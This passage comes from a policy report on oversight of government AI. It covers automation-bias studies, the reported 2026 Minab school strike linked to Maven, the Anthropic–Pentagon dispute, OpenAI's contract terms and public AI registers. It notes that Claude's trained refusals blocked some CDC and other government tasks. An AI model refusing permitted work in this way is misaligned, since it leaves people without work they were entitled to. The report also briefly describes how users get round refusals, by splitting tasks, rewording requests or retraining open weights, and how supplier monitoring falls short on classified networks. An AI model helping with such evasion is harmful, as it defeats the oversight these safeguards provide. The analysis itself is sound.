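*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, decided whether one of them showed enemies or civilians, and then chose whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answers in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. In both this study and Horowitz and Kahn's, people committed to an answer before receiving the machine's, so asking officers to decide first may not be enough to prevent overtrust.

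Training people to use AI does not reliably stop them from following its bad advice. In a small study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

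Other research found no special deference to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more closely than an identical one from a human expert. The civil servants may have been warier of algorithms because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used one to select parents for childcare-benefit fraud checks. The finding is only partly reassuring, since an official who defers equally to software and human experts can still approve a bad recommendation.

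An AI system's explanations can also mislead. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models invented reasons that suited the user's expectations but did not reflect how the model had reached its answer. They also cite evidence that such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. A reviewer therefore needs the underlying evidence, such as a dated photograph, as well as the system's explanation.

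The pace of work affects how many mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose 5% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch six in ten of the mistakes. Out of 1,000 targets, 50 are wrong and 20 of those get through. If the number of targets rises to 5,000 and the rushed reviewers catch only three in ten mistakes, 175 wrong targets get through, even though the software is just as accurate.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight can make a poor system look acceptable. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and then to show by experiment that their form of oversight works. An armed force could test its oversight by planting known errors among real recommendations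 and counting how many its officers catch.

### The Minab school strike

Maven was well established by the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in wars, records that the US military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which Hudson says should secure its funding and spread its use across the armed forces.

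One of the buildings hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. The fullest public account is Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The building had been part of the base until it was fenced off and converted more than a decade earlier. That morning, after bombs began falling on Tehran, teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when several munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound and the school collapsed.

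Airwars later identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13, and 26 members of staff. It puts the full toll at between 157 and 168, while Klare and others put it at more than 170. A UN mission also counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

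The evidence that American forces hit the school is strong, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The newspaper also verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighbouring base. Officials confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry pointed to the US military. Donald Trump said he did not think "it was us", but later said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

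Press reports, mostly citing unnamed officials, describe a series of failures that led to the strike. A letter from 25 Democratic senators summarises several of them (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a software tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases carried warnings that the intelligence on some targets was badly out of date. Two sources said senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, for the sake of "expediency".

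The Pentagon had weakened another safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts under the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had stopped the office's work updating lists of places that forces must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. Staff already knew the lists were out of date. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work.

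Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes, and O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes cited in press reports. But former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were at fault. Military Times says these officials pointed to outdated data that humans had prepared and fed into Maven. American forces made similar mistakes before Maven was in wide use. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with American strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in Afghanistan in 2021.

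These accounts are partly compatible. If the database listed the building as navy property, an accurate program would have repeated the error, and an officer who trusted the program would have had little reason to look for a school. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. He added that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that help prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

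Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at the time. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets in Iran, and that a human makes the final decision. Amnesty accuses him of shifting the blame. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic cannot say whether its model contributed to the deaths.

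The Pentagon received an investigator's report in April 2026 but, according to O'Connor, had still not released the findings by 26 November. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, it had accepted responsibility and given details in less than a month. Cohen's sources say commanders also held off on ordering the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all available intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced that stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. The senators asked for the full report and a public version by 20 July. Without the report, outsiders cannot confirm that Maven recommended the school site, or tell what the officers who approved the strike saw on their screens and how long they spent on it.

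If the press accounts are right, ordinary safety engineering could have stopped the error at several points. A requirement for current data would have flagged a record that was more than ten years old. Testing the databases together might have revealed that a note in one never reached the other. The system could also have blocked a target with an expired record until a named officer had looked at a recent image. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* quotes Bryant as saying that no one checked whether the site was still a military target or whether civilians were there. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war already requires.

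The reported warnings also affect whether the strike counts as error or misuse. If the rules for using the targeting data required someone to recheck old entries, a commander who knowingly skipped that step was using the system outside its approved conditions, even without intending to harm civilians. The unreleased report may contain the evidence needed to decide whether the strike was error or misuse.

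### Operators who do not want to comply

Safety standards work best when the people running a system want it to work properly. The standards help them find biased data, notice that performance has slipped, and learn from accidents. Standards are much weaker against an operator who intends to break the law. A police chief who wants to track political opponents could buy a certified crime-analysis tool, train the staff well and keep the data accurate, all of which would make the tracking more effective.

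Organisations supply much of the evidence of their own compliance. Under the AI Act, suppliers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems. An operator that hides a system's purpose can still show an inspector flawless documents, and it also holds the logs. If a minister or general orders the abuse, the official in charge of human oversight probably works for that person.

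Standards can still make some abuse harder. A single officer who looks up a former partner in a police database leaves a record, and a supervisor who reads the logs may notice. Detection is much less likely if the supervisor is involved, and less likely still if the agency never told anyone the system existed. In those cases, prevention depends on people the operator does not command, such as the software supplier, who can refuse to sell it or cut off access.

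## Restrictions set by AI suppliers

A company that sells AI to a government can limit how the AI is used by writing conditions into the contract, training the model to refuse some requests, and monitoring customers' accounts. All three work less well on a classified network. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also tested what happens when a supplier insists on its conditions with a customer powerful enough to punish it.

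### Contract terms, refusals and monitoring

A supplier's contract terms, which usually include a usage policy, can forbid a purpose that software could not recognise. For example, a policy can ban mass surveillance even though each search looks like ordinary police work. But the terms can't block misuse, and the supplier has to discover a breach before it can complain, sue or end the contract.

A trained refusal takes effect at the moment of the request, even if nobody at the company is watching. The model has only the text and files that the user provides, so it can't tell whether a list of phone numbers belongs to a terrorist cell or a trade union if the user lies about it. Users can also split a task into harmless-looking steps, or find wording that makes the model comply despite its training. Refusals can also block legitimate work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of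 California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the Anthropic dispute, describes how in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then adapted the agency's access.

A supplier can monitor accounts with software that scores each account's requests for signs of harmful use and can sometimes intervene. This can reveal a pattern that no single request would. It might expose an analyst who pastes case files into a commercial chatbot without the agency's knowledge. However, the supplier sees only what passes through its systems, not what officials do with the answers, and a careful user can spread the work over several accounts.

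On classified networks, suppliers may see almost nothing of how their models are used. The Pentagon uses a version of Claude called Claude Gov, which has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, which is consistent with Amodei's statement that he did not know whether the military had used Claude to choose targets in Iran. The monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The court record describes the usage policy there as "a purely contractual limit". The model itself carries only the restrictions Anthropic trained into it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it.

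Suppliers have the least control when they publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A licence can still forbid some uses, but the supplier has no user accounts to monitor and can't recall the copies. A skilled user can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither prohibition would stop an officer from using Claude to rank targets abroad and then approving the strikes, so the dispute did not concern the most common form of military decision support. The surveillance prohibition was more relevant, since it could cover software that picks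 out Americans for an official's attention.

The Pentagon had not previously treated these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

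Trust also suffered over one operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the court record linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

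On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, when Maven was reportedly still using Claude.

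On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, which Congress enacted after concerns arose in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### How the two rulings can stand together

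Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March while she considered the case. On 8 April, the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's need for AI during a war than to one company's possible losses.

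Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" sensitive military computer systems. She held that it covers covert acts, not open disagreement about a contract. By then, government lawyers had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that it would. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, failed to give it proper notice, and never seriously considered milder measures. Her ruling also covered Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal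 retaliation*.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted Anthropic's "noble intentions" but found them irrelevant. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks for government users.

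Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate deception because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She did not think Congress meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing limits that the government dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

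The two rulings do not conflict on what the laws mean. A supplier that openly builds limits into its product is not a saboteur under section 3252, but on the majority's reading it can still be a risk under the broader 2018 law. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for public criticism, while the majority in Washington found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused an essential contract term. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's public attacks on Anthropic, which may explain part of the difference. But Hegseth made both formal designations on the same day, after the same argument. For now, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that Pentagon contractors work on, but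 it does not apply to civilian agencies.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

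### Should the government or the supplier decide?

The government's first argument is about democracy. Voters choose a president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress makes the laws that both must follow, but nobody elects Anthropic's managers. Hegseth argued that if the company can forbid something that Congress allows, it has "veto power" over military operations. The appeals court's majority agreed that the president and the secretary must weigh the risks of a new technology. A company may still decline the work, as Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports the government's position. Thayer objects to a supplier that takes on essential military work while reserving control over lawful uses.

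The second, practical argument is that commanders need to know their software will work when they depend on it. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael said that Anthropic's negotiators had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception, which would be a serious problem during a battle. Testing may not remove the worry, because a model can behave unpredictably and nobody can fully inspect its reasoning. At the hearing in May, Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

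Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argued for a limit on Claude's use in weapons on grounds of reliability. It had trained and tested Claude, knew some of the ways the model fails, and did not believe Claude could safely run lethal weapons without human control. Amodei presented the limit as based on a supplier's knowledge of its product, not on a judgement about how to fight. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

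Anthropic argued for a limit on surveillance because AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may be able to lawfully buy records of people's movements and purchases, which a model can cheaply turn into a profile of each citizen. Such a use can be lawful even though legislators never considered it at that scale.

The government's point about democracy is strong when legislators have considered a use and permitted it, but weaker when they have not, especially if the agency that wants to use the system also decides in secret what is lawful. A company is still a poor substitute for a legislature, since a new owner or a financial crisis could suddenly change its policy.

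The fear that a model will fail during an operation applies more to trained refusals than to the contract terms at the centre of the dispute, because a contract clause can't switch off a model that the supplier can't reach. The Pentagon could test Claude for unwanted refusals and reject a version that had too many, though testers might miss a rare one. Anthropic's reliability argument may weaken as models improve, whereas better models strengthen its argument about surveillance.

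### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, including wording that the two sides added on 2 March after discussing surveillance further.

| | Anthropic's terms before the ban | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Use within Anthropic's policy | "All lawful purposes" |
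| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | Systems that Anthropic can't reach | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own safeguards |
| What the supplier can check | No access to prompts or risk scores | OpenAI says its software and security-cleared staff can verify its limits |

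OpenAI says that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did, which may well be true of monitoring. If the safeguards work as described, OpenAI can run and update software that checks for forbidden uses, which Anthropic could not do on the Pentagon's systems. The 2 March wording also addresses purchased data, one of the gaps in existing law. OpenAI says the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

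The weapons clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives less protection than a flat ban because it depends partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's rules, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published wording gives a full date only for the directive on autonomous weapons, and the clause on human control refers just to "law, regulation, or Department policy". As under Anthropic's terms, officers could still use the model to rank targets if a person approved each strike.

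In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the reported safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". In response to broader criticism, OpenAI said that cloud-only use rules out fully autonomous weapons, since those would need a model running on the weapon itself. That seems too confident, because a weapon with a reliable data link could receive instructions from a distant model. The contract and OpenAI's monitoring would still have to prevent such use.

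Other suppliers face the same demand, because Hegseth's January order applies to every contract for AI services. He told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised the same concerns. OpenAI says that several leading AI companies broadly share its limits, and that it asked the Pentagon to offer them all the same terms.

### What a refusal achieves when there are other suppliers

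Anthropic's refusal kept its model from the Pentagon but did not prevent the uses the company objected to. A customer with several capable suppliers can choose the one with the loosest terms. A refusal would have more effect if all the leading companies set the same limit, but even then a government could fall back on an open-weight model or, in the United States, invoke the Defense Production Act.

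Changing supplier takes time. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude because contractors had built it into their own products. A supplier has more bargaining power the more an operator depends on its model and the better that model is than its rivals. That power weakens once the operator can run a replacement alongside the original, so the Pentagon has good reason to keep several suppliers even when it has no dispute with any of them.

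A supplier that refuses to lift its restrictions can lose revenue. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers asked about the risks of dealing with it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier watching this case might keep its objections private or never raise them.

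The dispute brought the Pentagon's demands into public view and may have influenced the terms that followed. OpenAI added its wording on surveillance three days after the ban, though it says it did so to clarify its existing principles. Amodei's objections were public by then, which gave both OpenAI and the Pentagon a reason to address them.

Suppliers have more power over smaller customers. A police department can't declare a company a national security risk, and it may struggle to run a capable model on its own. If it uses a commercial service, the supplier can look for signs of misuse and close the account. On a classified system, even if the supplier can see what its customer is doing, secrecy rules may prevent its cleared staff from reporting it publicly. The staff could object inside the company or to the Pentagon, but courts, newspapers and the people under surveillance might never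 find out.

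## Public registers and disclosure

A public register is a list that government bodies publish of the AI systems they use. The operator has the duty to disclose, because a supplier may not know how its customer uses a system, or may not be free to tell anyone. Once a system is listed, legislators, journalists and the people it affects can ask questions about it. Most registers cover only civilian government, and auditors have found systems missing even there.

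### How the US federal inventory works

Federal law requires US agencies to keep an inventory of the AI they use or plan to use, and to publish it where practicable. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, decides what agencies must report and requires an inventory at least once a year. Each entry describes one use of AI by one part of an agency, so a single product can have several entries.

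Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in 2025, up 105% from 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%. The percentages differ because the two used different totals for 2024. Government Executive used 1,757, while Brookings' percentage is consistent with the figure of about 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). A Brookings researcher told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that some of the growth also comes from better reporting and a sharp increase in NASA's entries.

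Agencies must identify which of their uses are "high-impact", and they labeled 445 that way for 2025. OMB defines a use as high-impact when the system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For these uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it for harm, train staff and give people a way to appeal. The inventory has fields for reporting on each of these safeguards.

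Agencies classify their own systems, and OMB is the only office they must report to. Auditors occasionally check the entries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not verify whether the systems in its inventory were AI. GAO concluded that one of the two cybersecurity systems listed was not AI. In another review, GAO told 15 of 23 civilian agencies to complete or correct their inventories.

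The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to file inventories of their AI uses, so the Maven targeting system needs no entry. Other agencies can leave out national security uses. DHS excludes more than classified systems. *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) describes the department's list as covering "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, which leaves DHS to judge what counts as sensitive.

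### What one entry reveals

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, use to identify people. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) describes the app's entry in the DHS AI inventory. According to the entry, the app has been in operation since 20 May 2025, and DHS classes it as high-impact. It sends images of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS. ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models.

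That last statement is useful because a lawyer or a member of Congress can learn from it that CBP is the agency to ask about accuracy. But the entry gives no performance rate, so readers cannot estimate how many people the app misidentifies. If officers scanned 100,000 people whose records were not in the system, a false match rate of 0.1% would produce 100 wrong identifications, and a rate of 2% would produce 2,000. When asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE wrote that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results from them.

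The entry also came late for anyone who might have wanted to challenge the app's introduction. DHS published its 2025 inventory in January 2026, eight months after officers started using Mobile Fortify. An annual inventory allows a delay that long even when an agency follows the rules.

Short entries can also make a system seem worse than it is. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) gives the example of automated control of nuclear reactors. Engineers have widely studied and used such control methods, but they sound alarming in a list of AI uses. The essay also notes that prisons have used statistics to assign security classifications for decades, often with biased and ineffective results. A one-paragraph description does little to help readers tell a well-understood technique from a dangerous one.

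### Britain, the Netherlands and the EU

Britain's scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), covers tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. Departments publish their records in one place on the government's website. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) reproduces a minister's answer that departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies at some distance from ministers) have had to comply since February 2024. Among arm's-length bodies, only those that provide public services or deal with the public must comply.

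No law requires compliance with the ATRS. In an answer of 24 February 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the technology minister Ian Murray said the government enforces it through spending controls. A team seeking money for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing a record. This gives officials a strong reason to promise a record, but less reason to publish it once they have the money. A tool that needs no new money, such as an AI feature that a supplier adds to existing software, may never trigger the check.

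Murray also said that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". When asked separately whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, he pointed to the ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament. Without a full count of tools, nobody can calculate what share of them the published records cover.

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government bodies which AI systems they used or had used. All of them replied, according to the Dutch edition (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*), and together they named 433 systems. Only 5% of these, about 22, were in the national Algorithm Register.

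The low figure is partly excusable, because the bodies described 167 of the 433 systems as experimental and had already ended another 141. But even if every registered system was among the remaining 125 or so, more than four in five of those were missing from the register. The auditors also found that the bodies had an incentive to classify systems as low risk, since high-risk ones will have to meet extra conditions under the EU's AI Act. The bodies put most of their systems in the "minimal risk" class. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was working as they had hoped.

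The finding drew questions in both houses of the Dutch parliament. Members of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, asked in writing why so few systems were in the register (Tweede Kamer, 2025). In answer to another of their questions, the government said that all AI systems, including those with limited risks, must comply with existing law. Senators in the upper house, the Eerste Kamer, described the figure as 5% of high-risk systems, whereas the Court's English summary applies it to all systems. The senators' version would be much more serious, because a missing entry for a speech-to-text program matters less than one for software that selects people for investigation.

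Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers must register high-risk systems in a database covering all member states, and public bodies must register their use of them. Entries for police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national regulators can read. These entries omit the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of its effects on people's rights, though the regulators can use their other powers to ask for more. The Act exempts systems that serve only defence or national security, so they will not appear in the database. The database will contain little information about benefits offices or police forces until the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027.

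| Scheme | Who files | Basis | Exempt or hidden from the public | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories | Federal agencies | Law and OMB rules | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, national security uses elsewhere | 3,611 uses for 2025, 445 of them high-impact |
| UK ATRS | Departments and many arm's-length bodies | Government policy, enforced through spending approval | Tools that neither significantly influence decisions nor deal with the public | No central count of tools |
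| Dutch Algorithm Register | Government bodies | Mostly voluntary at the time of the 2024 audit | Depends on what each body chooses to publish | 5% of 433 AI systems in 2024 |
| EU database | Suppliers and public bodies | AI Act | Police, migration, asylum and border entries; no entries for defence or national security | High-risk duties for listed uses start in December 2027 |

Australia relies on statements in which each agency describes its use of AI in general terms. The Department of Home Affairs replaced its statement in August 2026, according to *Department of Home Affairs* on APS AI Tracker, an independent site that logs changes to these statements. The new statement names two systems, the SmartGate passport gates and Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and commits the department to keeping a registry of its operational AI. Such statements are easier to read than a spreadsheet with hundreds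 of rows, but outsiders cannot use them to count or compare systems.

### When human review lowers the label

DHS's use of the high-impact label has been the most contested. Of the 238 uses in its inventory, DHS classed 55 as high-impact and 134 as not, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. Brookings counts 86 uses that support law enforcement, and Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS classed 35 law enforcement uses as high-impact. OMB presumes that many such uses are high-impact but lets agencies decide that a particular one is not. FedScoop found that DHS appeared to do this often.

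One example is ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting), which ICE uses to find people it may deport. DHS determined that ELITE was not high-impact, on the grounds that the software extracts addresses from records such as warrants and officers then review and validate the leads before deciding what to do. Another example is the surveillance towers on the border made by the defence company Anduril, which detect people, vehicles and animals and alert border agents when a detected object is probably a person. DHS argued that the AI "merely alerts" agents when something it has learned to recognise comes into view.

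Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that agents cannot scan the whole border, so alerts determine where they go, and they never review the places where the software detected nothing. She also argues that officers cannot form an independent view of a case once they have seen the software's output, so the output always becomes part of the basis for what they do next.

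Her second argument is too broad if it makes every system high-impact. An agent who receives an alert can check whether the image shows a person or a cow, and an officer can check an address against the original warrant. The argument about selection is stronger, because an officer who confirms that an address is correct has not checked why the software selected that person rather than another.

OMB's wording also supports DHS's position less than the department's explanations imply. An output need only be "a" principal basis for a decision, so an officer's judgement can be another. If human review were enough to avoid the label, the label could never apply to a decision-support system, because a person always makes the formal decision. Under the Biden administration, the test was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and a tool like ELITE would have been more likely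 to meet it.

Other agencies have used the same reasoning. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had downgraded. Nine of these were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including tools for ranking threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. However, 85% of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 stayed in the top category.

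An AI system labeled high-impact may still lack the safeguards, because agencies' chief AI officers can waive OMB's requirements. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the chief AI officer at DHS can now also waive any requirement in the department's own directive, including its bans on particular uses.

### Late, incomplete and deleted entries

Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses that agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information on safeguards. OMB had told agencies to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the minimum standards by 3 April 2026. DHS did not publish its update until July, so for three months outsiders could not tell whether it had complied.

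FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the update with the January version and found several changes that DHS had not explained. CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers and erased the safeguard information it had filled in. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", a stage with lighter requirements, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". DHS removed one customer-service tool from the list.

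Some of the changes made the inventory more accurate. DHS reclassified one airport-screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE corrected the entry for a translation tool that officers used in immigration interviews, adding details of its supplier and risks. The corrected entry showed that the tool had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

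ICE also retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people awaiting immigration decisions were to abscond. The score took into account how closely ICE was already supervising a person. As Lawfare explains, people under stricter supervision were more likely to get a high score, which could justify even stricter supervision. To expose this flaw, an entry would have needed to say what went into the score, not just call the tool a risk score.

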